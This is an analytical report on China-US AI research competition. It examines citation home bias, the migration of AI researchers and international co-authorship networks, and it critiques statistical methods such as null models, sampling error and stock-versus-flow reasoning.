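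| | Citations from home | Share of world papers | Home bias (difference) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | 15.5 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 |

China's home bias in citations was the largest of any major country, and the largest in 18 of the 20 fields. It was already 28.5 points for papers from 2000 and rose steadily afterwards. Adjusting for geographic distance and language differences changed the result little. China's home bias in trade was among the lowest, so the researchers suggest that the cause lies in its research environment, but they did not test possible causes.

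Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a null model by randomly reshuffling the citations among about 45 million papers in Web of Science, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and the years of the citing and cited papers. They then divided the actual share of each country's citations that went to its own papers by the share in the reshuffled network, which is the share expected by chance. The ratio was above 1 for all five countries they compared, so researchers in each favoured work from their own country. But China's ratio was comparatively low and had been falling.

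Much of the disagreement comes from whether studies subtract a country's share of the world's papers from the share of its citations that come from home, or divide by it. The ratio tends to fall as a country grows, even if citing habits don't change. Suppose half the citations to a country's papers always come from home and the rest come from the whole world at random. When the country publishes 5% of the world's papers, its home share of citations is 52.5%, or 10.5 times its share of papers. When it publishes 25%, its home share is 62.5%, or 2.5 times its share of papers. The difference also shrinks, from 47.5 to 37.5 percentage points. China's falling ratio is therefore weak evidence that its preference for home has declined, and growth alone does not easily explain the rising difference that Qiu and colleagues found.

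Their benchmark has a different weakness. A Chinese paper from 2018 can only receive citations from 2018 onwards, when China's share of world papers was well above its 14.9% average for the whole period. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the years fixed. But even if the benchmark were 25.8%, the country's share of articles in the leading journals in 2021, China's bias would be 31 points, still the highest in the table.

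Some of this bias may be justified. Deng and colleagues note that when a country leads a field, much of the best work to cite is its own, and their null model does not control for field. Qiu and colleagues control for field, but only at the level of broad fields such as chemistry, so they could still mistake specialisation in a narrower topic for bias.

### Foreign neglect and the effect on rankings

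A country's share of home citations can also be high because foreign researchers cite its papers too little. If foreign researchers had cited Chinese papers twice as often, China's home share would have been 40% instead of 57%, without any change in what Chinese researchers cited.

There is good evidence of such neglect. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022 with a model that accounts for the distance between cities. American and Chinese researchers both strongly preferred work from their own country. American researchers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese researchers were much more inclined to cite American work.

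*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar divide among 1,792 NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but received 9% of the citations made by American papers. American papers made up 60% of the sample and received 34% of the citations made by Chinese papers. These figures probably overstate the divide, because they include citations to older papers from outside the conference, which are less likely to be Chinese. The sample also excludes multinational companies and papers with authors in more than one of the regions studied.

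To correct the rankings for home bias, Qiu and colleagues reduce each country's home citations to the number its size predicts, which is the same as multiplying its total citations by one minus its home bias. This reduces China's citations from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. In citations per paper, China falls from 14th to 20th. The United States stays first on both measures.

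This correction may understate China's influence because it removes excess home citations without adding back the foreign citations that Chinese papers miss when researchers abroad overlook them. The ranking also pools 22 years in which China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%, so fourth place describes the whole period better than recent work.

The same correction would probably narrow China's lead over the United States in AI citations but not reverse it. If the biases Qiu and colleagues measured across all 20 fields also held for AI in 2024, China's share of citations in the AI Index would fall from 20.6% to 11.9%, and the American share from 12.6% to 10.6%.

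## Where AI researchers train, work and move

A country's future output of papers and citations depends on where researchers train, where they take jobs and whether they stay. Studies that trace AI researchers' careers show that most of the leading Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed there, yet the number of researchers moving to the country has reportedly collapsed. Both findings can be true, though they may seem to conflict, because researchers already in the country can stay while fewer new ones arrive.

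### The Global AI Talent Tracker

The best-known study is the Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo. It covers authors of papers at NeurIPS, which accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, or 21.6% of submissions. According to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the study, MacroPolo looked at about 700 authors of randomly chosen papers. The final sample had 675. The researchers looked up each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer.

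MacroPolo treats the country of an author's first degree as their country of origin. The think tank Interface uses the same rule, and its *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) defends it on the grounds that only 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries are international. The proportion may be higher among future AI researchers. Under this rule, someone who grew up in Shanghai and took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American, and someone who graduated in Beijing, moved to Boston and became a US citizen counts as Chinese.

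The country where a researcher is counted as working can depend on whether a study uses the employer's headquarters or the researcher's physical location. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which covers the 2018 conference, uses headquarters, so it counts a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), which reports the 2019 results, uses headquarters in one chart and physical location in another. The same person in Beijing can therefore count as part of the American workforce in one chart and as a researcher who stayed in China in the other.

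MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and The Economist did so for 2025. In the table, the 2025 percentages come from City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* and the number of papers from KrASIA. The shares working in each country come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
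|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% | – |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | – |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Of those, share working in China | 34–37% | at most about 60% | nearly 70% |

The last row gives a range for 2019 because the two rules produce different results. Of the Chinese-educated authors, 34% were physically in China and 37% worked for Chinese institutions. MacroPolo did not publish a figure for 2022, but it can be roughly estimated from the other rows. If everyone at a Chinese institution had a first degree from China, 28/47, or 60%, of the Chinese-educated authors worked at one. Any foreign-educated staff at those institutions would lower the figure. The same calculation for 2019 gives 38%, close to the published figures.

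The United States owed much of its lead in 2019 to immigration. Only 31% of the researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in the US, compared with 27% in China and 11% each in India and Europe. Most of those with foreign first degrees had come for graduate school. Among Chinese researchers who finished graduate school in the US, 88% had stayed to work.

MacroPolo found that 42% of the AI researchers in its 2022 sample worked outside the country of their first degree, down from 55% in 2019. Nearly all the Indian-educated researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India.

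### Sampling error

If MacroPolo had drawn its 675 authors one at a time, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/675). For the 29% with Chinese first degrees, that is 3.4 percentage points. But MacroPolo sampled papers, and co-authors often come from the same country, so four authors of one paper provide less information than four authors of different papers.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the average number of sampled authors per paper, and *ρ* measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 (no more alike than authors picked at random) to 1 (always from the same country). The next table is based on four authors per paper.

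| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin on the 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 675 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 355 | ±4.7 points |
| 1 | 4.0 | 169 | ±6.8 points |

China's rise from 29% to 47% is too large to be sampling error. Even if co-authors always shared a country of origin, the margin of error on the difference between two samples of this size would be only about ten points. The further rise to about 50% could easily be chance, since the 2022 figure alone would have a margin of at least 3.8 points.

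Figures for smaller groups are less certain. The 2019 sample included about 180 Chinese-educated researchers, calculated from the 100 at US institutions, who made up 56% of the group. The margin of error on the share who worked in China is about seven points if co-authors are independent and up to 14 if they are not. The rise in that share from about a third to nearly 70% is far larger than either margin. But MacroPolo's 2018 finding that 78% of Chinese researchers stayed in the United States after graduate school came from a sample of 14 people, with a margin of 22 points, so the 88% reported a year later is not evidence of a change.

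Missing data would bias these figures even in a larger sample. For 2018, MacroPolo left out some authors at Chinese institutions because it couldn't find where they had taken their first degree. Most had probably studied in China, so omitting them would lower both China's share of authors and the share of Chinese researchers who stayed there.

### Who stays and who arrives

Sheehan worked on the original Talent Tracker. In 2025, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-educated researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019. They found 87 still at US institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three elsewhere. A loss of 13% over six years is about 2.3% a year. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. The 87 may include people who moved to an American company's laboratory in China,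 because the count goes by institution.

The researchers in a country at a given time are a stock, and the number who arrive or leave each year is a flow. The two are related by a simple equation:

stock next year = stock this year − departures + arrivals

Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group of people, which measures only departures. A student who stayed in Beijing in 2023 instead of moving to the United States, as they once would have, can't appear in a list of people who were already in the United States in 2019. If a country starts with 1,000 foreign researchers and loses 2.3% of them each year, while arrivals fall from 100 a year to 25, tracking the original 1,000 will show the departures but not the fall in arrivals.

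| Year | Arrivals | Departures | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 23 | 1,077 |
| 2 | 85 | 25 | 1,137 |
| 3 | 70 | 26 | 1,181 |
| 4 | 55 | 27 | 1,209 |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 1,221 |
| 6 | 25 | 28 | 1,218 |

After six years, 870 of the original 1,000 are still there, which matches the Carnegie result, even though arrivals have fallen by three-quarters. The total starts to shrink only in the sixth year, when departures exceed arrivals.

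A growing share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors work in China, which leads Sheehan and Zhuang to suspect that fewer Chinese researchers are now moving to the United States. They acknowledge that their data on this are limited. The share could also rise without any fall in emigration if institutions in China are training many more people who publish at NeurIPS and would have stayed anyway.

The conference figures suggest that this growth at home accounts for much of the change. Chinese-educated authors working outside China fell from 18% or 19% of all authors in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. But NeurIPS accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number of Chinese-educated authors abroad roughly tripled, while the number in China grew about twelvefold. These figures don't rule out a recent fall in arrivals in the United States,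 because many of the researchers abroad in 2025 could have left China years earlier. A direct test would be to count how many of the people who finished a first degree in China in a given year went abroad for graduate school.

Growth within China can change the balance as much as a mass return would. In 2020, MacroPolo calculated that if every Chinese-educated researcher in the United States had to return to China, the United States would lose 29% of its top researchers. Its share of the world total would fall from 59% to about 42%, and China's would rise from 11% to about 28%. The two countries had those shares in 2022 without any such expulsion.

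A count of departures also gives each person the same weight. Of the ten researchers who moved to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

### The reported 89% fall

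Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The data come from Zeki, a commercial firm that identifies people from papers, data repositories and new models. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) describes the dataset as proprietary, so outside researchers cannot easily check it.

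The detailed section of the AI Index gives net flow (arrivals minus departures), not the number of people moving to the country. Net flow to the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% fall since 2017 comes from the same series, net flow was about 236 in 2017 and rose before falling by 92% between 2022 and 2025. In that case, "since 2017" wrongly suggests a steady decline.

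Net flow can also fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 500 people arrived and 264 left in the first year, and 150 arrived and 124 left in the last. Net flow would fall 89%, from 236 to 26, while arrivals fell 70%. Stanford HAI's chapter on policy charts arrivals and departures separately and describes both as declining, so part of the change is that people are moving less in both directions. Delays in the data could exaggerate this decline. If Zeki detects a move only when someone publishes from a new address, its counts of arrivals and departures for the latest year will be too low.

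These flows are small compared with the number of AI experts already in the United States. Stanford HAI charts a 12-month average, and the published values are all close to multiples of one-twelfth, so they are probably averages of monthly counts. If so, the country had a net gain of about 310 people in 2025 and 3,900 a year at the peak. Zeki identified 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, so the net gain was about 0.1% of that total, and would have been under 2% even at the peak rate. Low arrivals would hardly change the total within a year or two, but they could over a decade.

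The figure often appears in discussions of competition with China. Fortune (2026) noted that more researchers were still entering the United States than leaving, then reported economists' warnings that the country could lose its edge over China. But Zeki identifies talent outside China, so a researcher who moves from Tsinghua to Stanford may enter its data as a new American author rather than as an arrival, and one who returns to Beijing may disappear from the data. The data can include Chinese citizens who move to the United States from Singapore or Britain, but are a poor guide to movement between China and the United States.

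India probably accounts for much of the fall. Stanford HAI describes the US and Indian flows as near mirror images, because the United States has been the main destination for Indian AI researchers. The 89% figure therefore neither contradicts the Carnegie finding nor confirms that fewer Chinese researchers are moving to the United States.

### The people behind DeepSeek

Another approach is to trace the people who built a successful AI system. Zegart and Johnston (2025) did this in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, which studies the Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled American systems in January 2025. They took the names on DeepSeek's first five papers, found their profiles in OpenAlex and listed every institution recorded for each person. Their June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution (2026), added the papers on DeepSeek's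 V3.2 and V4 models.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese affiliations only | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half the authors with a known history had never published from an institution outside China, which is strong evidence that people can acquire frontier skills in China. But Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* is wrong to call the team "entirely educated in China", unless nearly all the recorded US affiliations are errors. The core team may have had more foreign experience than the rest. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had exclusively Chinese affiliations, although some of the others may have had no affiliation on record.

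The 53.5% leaves out 85 authors with no known affiliation. The share would be 65% if all of them had worked only in China, and 41% if none had. Authors with no recorded affiliation have probably published little, and many may be young people in their first job, so the true share is more likely to be above 53.5% than below it.

OpenAlex has difficulty distinguishing people who share a name, which matters a great deal here because many of the authors have common Chinese names. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and a health company among the current American employers of DeepSeek authors. OpenAlex may have merged some of these authors with medical researchers of the same name. Any such mistake lowers the share of authors who appear to have worked only in China.

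Merged profiles would also distort the Hoover Institution's finding that the 80 authors with a US affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations. Combining two people's records adds both affiliations and citations, so it would produce this pattern even if training in the United States made no difference. OpenAlex could also split one person's work into two profiles, which can make a researcher with early American papers look as if they never left China.

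Hoover also reports that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and concludes that the United States has a problem keeping the researchers it trains. The sample can't support that conclusion. People who wrote papers for a Chinese company are very likely to work in China, and the Chinese students who stayed at Google or Stanford are not on DeepSeek's author lists. The Carnegie study started with Chinese researchers who were already in the United States, which is the right group for measuring how many stay. DeepSeek's author lists are more useful for showing where a successful Chinese company finds its staff.

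### Who the samples leave out

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, but that figure is the share of submitted papers accepted. Someone who submits five papers, each with a 21.6% chance of acceptance, has about a 70% chance of having at least one accepted. A prolific author in a large laboratory is therefore much more likely to enter the sample than an equally able researcher who writes one paper a year.

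The results also depend on how selective the sample is. MacroPolo estimated that about a quarter of all authors at the 2018 conference were Chinese-born. In the much smaller group of 113 whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, only ten were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at, or were about to join, US institutions.

NeurIPS has kept its acceptance rate between about 21% and 26% as it has grown. It accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 (24.5% of submissions), up from 1,428 in 2019, and these represent a far larger group of researchers. A country's share of authors can therefore fall while its number of authors rises. If authors increased in line with papers, the number at US institutions grew by about a third between 2019 and 2022, even though the US share dropped from 59% to 42%. The mix of authors also depends on which laboratories choose to submit, which a 2026 dispute over the conference's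 rules may affect.

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling error by counting every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, with each affiliation recorded once per paper. Tsinghua University came first and Google second, according to KrASIA's account of the data. The data cover where authors work but not where they studied, and an author with both a university post and a company job counts for both institutions.

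Counts of conference authors miss the many engineers who build data pipelines or keep thousands of chips running and never publish. Researchers can also drop out of the sample when they change jobs. Of the 87 researchers who remained at US institutions in the Carnegie study, 41 worked for companies in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang found them by searching for each person by name, but a new sample of NeurIPS authors would miss anyone whose employer no longer lets them publish. Secrecy at American companies could therefore lower the measured US share even if no researchers left the country.

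Company reports such as DeepSeek's list many more of the people involved, but they also include staff outside research and engineering. Zegart and Johnston found that 148 of the V3 paper's 197 listed authors worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. The share of a company's listed authors who trained in China therefore only approximates the share of its AI experts who did.

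Professional profiles can identify people who don't publish. Interface used them to study 1.6 million AI workers, and its *Technical Tiers* (2025) separates deep-learning specialists from software developers and non-technical staff. But these data leave out China's domestic workforce. In Interface's data, the Indian-educated share of AI workers in the United States rose from 15.6% in 2024 to 19.0% in 2025, while Zeki's figures show hardly any net gain from abroad. The two sources cover different populations, and a share can rise because other groups shrink. More complete profiles may also account for some of the 3.4-point rise, which is large for one year.

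The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* lists two ways besides migration that a country's supply of experts can change: universities train new people, and existing workers switch into or out of AI. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they also awarded 1,484 in computer science, and many of those graduates could do AI work. The report also notes that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school, who would have no first degree for MacroPolo to trace.

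## Collaboration networks between countries

China is the top partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union in AI research, according to the Digital Science analysis that Ellis reports. Yet *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found that China and the United States write fewer joint papers than two countries of their size would if their researchers chose foreign partners at random, and that the shortfall has grown since 2000. The two findings are compatible because a country's top partner is the one with which it writes the most papers, and China publishes so much that it will be near the top of most countries' lists.

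The US National Science Board, in *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023), counted 13,631 AI articles with authors in both the United States and China between 2003 and 2022, more than for any other pair of countries. The most prolific pair that included neither country, Britain and Germany, had 2,166. The US-China articles made up 10% of American output and 5% of Chinese output, which fits Digital Science's finding that China needs these partnerships less than its partners do. Even in AI safety, China has been the largest foreign collaborator of American researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), although most American work in that field has no foreign co-authors.

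### Measuring a country's position

Centrality measures how important a node's position in a network is, and there are several kinds. Suppose that among five countries, A and B have 40 joint papers, A and C have 30, B and C have 20, C and D have 5, and D and E have 2.

| Country | Degree | Strength | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 0 | 0.92 |
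| C | 3 | 55 | 4 | 0.80 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.07 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

A country's degree is the number of other countries with which it has at least one joint paper, and its strength is the total number of joint papers across all its links. A country with a high degree has contacts in many places. Researchers in a country with high strength have worked a lot with foreigners, which gives them more chances to pick up skills not described in papers.

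A country's betweenness is the number of pairs of other countries whose shortest path runs through it. If a pair has several equally short paths, only the fraction that run through the country is counted. For example, if the only shortest paths through country C are those linking A and B to D and E, C scores 4. Researchers in a country with high betweenness can hear early about work in groups that have no direct contact with each other, and can influence what each group learns about the other. But this only matters for knowledge that travels through people, since researchers in E can read A's papers without help from C or D.

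Eigenvector centrality gives a country a high score if it has strong links to other countries with high scores. Country *i*'s score is

*x*ᵢ = (1/λ) × the sum over all partners *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of joint papers and λ is the constant that makes all the scores consistent (the largest eigenvalue of the table of joint papers). The scores above are scaled so that the highest is 1. A comes first because its partners also work a lot with each other. D has as many partners as A but scores 0.07, since it has few joint papers with anyone. A high score suggests access to the most active part of the network, though a country can get one through a single very strong link.

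A single paper can change a country's betweenness a great deal. If researchers in A and D write one paper together, C's betweenness falls from 4 to 1, although C has lost no partners or joint work. A weighted version of the measure treats links with more papers as shorter. If the length of a link is 1 divided by its number of papers, C still scores 4, because the path from A to D through C is shorter than the new direct link.

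*Network Evolution and National Interests* (Wagner and Cai, 2026) found the same contrast in 136.6 million publications from all fields of science. On a scale from 0 to 1, unweighted US betweenness fell from about 0.17 in 2003 to 0.035 in 2024, while weighted US betweenness stayed above 0.9. Other countries began to work with each other directly, and China did not take over the American role. China's unweighted score stayed close to zero, and its weighted score reached only about 0.10.

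The network's global efficiency, the average across pairs of countries of 1 divided by the number of steps between them, rose from 0.60 to 0.77. If no two countries were more than two steps apart, the share of pairs with a direct link must have risen from about 20% to 54%. Wagner and Cai left out conference papers, so their data exclude much AI research, but computer science was among the fields where the US decline was fastest.

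### What to expect from two large countries

Strength and centrality describe a country's position, but they don't show whether a particular link is unusually strong. In an example from Gallo and colleagues, researchers in Italy wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in France in 2021, while researchers in Tunisia wrote 52. But Italy had 3,630 international collaborations that year and Tunisia had 352, so France accounted for about 5% of Italy's total and 15% of Tunisia's.

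To judge any pair this way, an analyst needs an expected number of joint papers. The simplest formula is

expected papers = (strength of the first country × strength of the second) / sum of all countries' strengths

Batagelj (2025), in *OpenAlex2Pajek*, applies this formula to co-authorship among all the world's countries. He then divides the actual number by the expected number to get an activity index, where 1 means as expected. In the French example, France's strength and the world total are the same for both partners, so Tunisia's index with France is about 2.7 times Italy's. The National Science Board used a similar index for AI and found the highest value, about 30, between Slovakia and Czechia.

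The largest link in a network can still be weaker than expected. For example, a network might have two large countries and six small ones. The large countries write 100 papers with each other, each large country writes 50 with every small country, and each pair of small countries writes two. A large country has a strength of 400, a small one has 110, and the strengths of all eight countries add up to 1,460. The formula predicts 400 × 400 / 1,460 ≈ 110 papers between the two large countries, slightly more than the 100 they wrote. It predicts about 30 between a large country and a small one, far fewer than the 50 they wrote.

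This formula also assigns each large country 110 international papers with itself, which is impossible, and this flaw matters most for the largest countries. If the calculation excludes these papers but keeps each country's total correct, the expected number of papers between the two large countries rises to about 181.

### The maximum-entropy model

Gallo and colleagues use a more elaborate null model that keeps two features of each country, its degree and its strength. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the possibilities. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to possible networks **W**, the model picks the one with the highest entropy,

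*S* = −Σ *P*(**W**) ln *P*(**W**)

on the condition that each country's average degree and strength match the real ones. Everything else is left as random as it can be, so the model has no information about distance, language or politics.

The solution gives each country two numbers, *x* for its tendency to have many partners and *y* for its tendency to write many joint papers. For countries *i* and *j*, the probability of *w* joint papers is

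- (1 − *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ) / *D* if *w* = 0
- *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ)ʷ(1 − *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ) / *D* if *w* is 1 or more

where *D* = 1 − *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ + *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers found the values of *x* and *y* that fit each year's network, then generated 500 random networks per year. For every pair of countries, they compared the real number of joint papers *w* with the average E[*w*] and standard deviation σ[*w*] across the random networks:

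*z* = (*w* − E[*w*]) / σ[*w*]

A *z*-score of 2 means that the real number is two standard deviations above the expected one.

Each pair of the eight imaginary countries has at least one joint paper, so in the model every link is certain and the standard deviation of a pair's number of joint papers is √(E(E − 1)), where E is the expected number.

| Pair | Joint papers | Expected by the simple formula | Expected by maximum entropy | *z* |
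|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large countries | 100 | 110 | 259 | −0.6 |
| One large, one small | 50 | 30 | 24 | 1.1 |
| Two small countries | 2 | 8 | 13 | −0.9 |

The two methods agree on the direction in every row, but maximum entropy predicts more than twice as many papers between the two large countries as the other method. Ruling out self-collaboration explains about half of the difference. The rest arises because the maximum entropy model limits how much a small country is likely to write with any one partner, so more of the large countries' expected papers are with each other.

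The standard deviations are also nearly as large as the expected numbers. A pair with many expected papers therefore needs about three times the expected number to reach a *z*-score of 2, while two large countries that stopped working together completely would still have a score of only about −1. A small negative *z*-score between the United States and China can thus correspond to a large shortfall.

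### Two poles and the countries between them

Gallo and colleagues took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, leaving out those with no known location, and added about 1.2 million other papers that cite them. They built one network from joint papers and another from citations between countries.

China and the United States have had more joint papers and mutual citations than any other pair of countries since 2008, and both numbers kept growing until 2021. The expected numbers grew faster, so the *z*-scores fell. This resolves the conflict with Digital Science's findings, because a partnership can be the largest in the world and still fall further below its expected size every year.

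A link counted as significant if its average *z*-score from 2017 to 2021 was above 2. The United States and China had a similar number of international collaborations overall, but the United States had more significant partners. It had 46, across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical ties, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong.

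Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant links with less productive neighbours but not with each other, so their significant partners are not the ones with the most to teach them. Gallo and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that European AI research lacks internal integration, but it may partly result from the model. In the example of eight countries, the model predicted so much collaboration between the two large ones that their link looked weak, while their links with small countries looked strong.

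To study change over time, the researchers followed each pair's *z*-scores for joint papers and for citations from 2000 to 2021, and grouped the trends by shape. Among the 30 countries with the most AI papers, they found these movements:

| Direction of change | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
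| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, with no clear trend for the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

These are trends rather than levels of collaboration; India, for example, moved away from the United States but still had a significant link with it at the end of the period. The grouping also depends on how the researchers define a trend. When they compared only 2000 and 2021, Australia and Spain had moved closer to both poles.

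They repeated the analysis in two ways. The first corrects for variation in each country's strength between random networks, which inflates the standard deviations. This correction made the gap between the United States and China more significant and changed a few countries' groups, with Australia moving closer to both, and Russia and Saudi Arabia moving away from the United States. The second starts with the real network and repeatedly swaps partners between pairs of links, so every country keeps its exact strength in each random version. It again showed the United States and China moving apart, and Britain and Germany moving towards the United States.

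But under this second check, no country was moving closer to both poles. Canada, Italy and Japan were approaching neither, while France, Israel and the Netherlands were approaching only one. Gallo and colleagues prefer their main model because the swapping method may need an impractical number of swaps when some links are very heavy. That is reasonable, but it means the finding that these countries are bridges depends on one family of models. The study's policy advice relies most on this finding, since it recommends that both powers try to keep the bridge countries as partners.

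None of these versions accounts for geography. Wu and colleagues accounted for it with a gravity model, in which collaboration between two cities grows with their output and shrinks with the distance between them. They also found that researchers were much more likely to collaborate within a country than across a border at a similar distance. Beijing and Boston are far apart, so some of the shortfall between China and the United States would exist without any rivalry. But distance has not changed since 2000, so it is a poor explanation for the widening gap.

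The choice of null model affects the measured level of collaboration more than the trend. Batagelj applied the simple formula to all fields of science in 2023 and found that collaboration within a group including China, the United States, Britain and Japan was about as expected. The two studies cover different fields and years, but the simple formula generally makes collaboration between two countries with very large research output look closer to the expected level. Anyone claiming that the two countries collaborate "less than expected" therefore needs to state how the expected level was calculated.

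### After 2021

The network in that study ends before the release of ChatGPT and before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) continue to 2025 with 1.4 million publications from Web of Science. They divide the history of AI collaboration into four phases:

1. a Western-led network with a single centre (2000–2009)
2. the rise of China as a second centre (2010–2016)
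3. peak collaboration amid political strain (2017–2021)
4. a split into two camps (2022–2025)

They also find that China has the most publications, while the United States keeps more structural influence. Similarly, in the small network above, the country with the most joint papers was not the one that connected the others.

Joint papers can reach their highest number while falling further below expectation, so the third phase need not contradict the long decline that Gallo and colleagues measured. Zhang told The Wire China that the partnership between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019. The *Polarization* study shows joint papers still rising up to 2021, so the two databases give somewhat different dates for the peak. Web of Science is more selective, and the two studies define AI separately.

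The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) found that collaboration between the United States and China in research on 74 critical technologies peaked in 2019. According to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, compared with slightly more than a quarter now. The United States is still China's largest partner. ASPI gives more weight to papers written only by researchers from the two countries and less to those with many authors from other countries, so large international projects have little effect on the result.

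Conference papers offer weaker evidence of a split. Li and colleagues found that collaboration between the two countries made up about 12.4% of international collaboration at 13 leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2024, more than for any other pair of countries. At the machine-learning conferences, the share was only about 8%. International collaboration overall also fell steeply at those conferences, to 5% of all co-author pairs, and the researchers suspect tension between the two countries was the cause.

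Missing data could also explain that fall. Over the same period, the share of machine-learning papers with an industry author dropped to 11% in their data, although Google and other companies remained major contributors to these conferences. Li and colleagues identify both countries and companies from the affiliations in OpenAlex. If the database is missing many affiliations for these conferences, both kinds of collaboration would appear to collapse at the same time.

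### Do joint papers make better research?

If American and Chinese researchers do better work together, both countries lose something when they collaborate less. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It assigns each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. It then compares American-led papers with and without a co-author in China, and Chinese-led papers with and without a co-author in the United States.

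Teams that span China and the United States tend to be larger, and in China their leaders more often work at top institutions. The researchers therefore compared only papers that matched on year, team size and the last author's institution. They measured impact by citations in the first two years. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had a citation advantage throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years.

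If a country's papers with foreign co-authors are cited more than its domestic papers, this could mean that collaboration improves research, or that stronger researchers are more likely to collaborate. Suppose that strong teams write a fifth of a country's papers and average 30 citations per paper, while other teams average 10, whoever the co-authors are. If strong teams write half their papers with foreign co-authors and other teams write 5% of theirs that way, joint papers will average about 24 citations and domestic papers about 12, so collaboration will appear to double a paper's citations even though it has no effect on them.

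The study itself shows evidence of such selection. Researchers who had moved from the United States to China were more experienced, productive and highly cited than other researchers in China. Americans appeared on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for similar researchers who had not moved. For researchers who had moved from China to the United States, the equivalent figures for work with researchers in China were 42% and 1.5%. Many joint papers therefore come from people with unusually strong records, and matching papers by the last author's institution does not remove that difference.

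AlShebli and colleagues made several checks, the most useful of which compared papers with the same last author. The advantage remained, so better laboratory heads cannot explain all of it. The check does not rule out that a laboratory head brings foreign partners into the most promising projects, or that the foreign co-author is better than the local one who would have taken their place.

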